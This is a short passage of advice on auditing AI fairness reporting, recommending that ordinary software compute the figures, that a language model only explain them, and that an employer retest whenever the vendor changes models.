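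Ordinary software, rather than the language model, should calculate every figure in the final report. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) similarly uses established formulas to calculate the fairness effects and a language model to help explain them. The explanation can still be wrong, but a reader can check it against the figures. The employer should repeat all the tests whenever the vendor changes the language model, because the new one may interpret the same policy differently.
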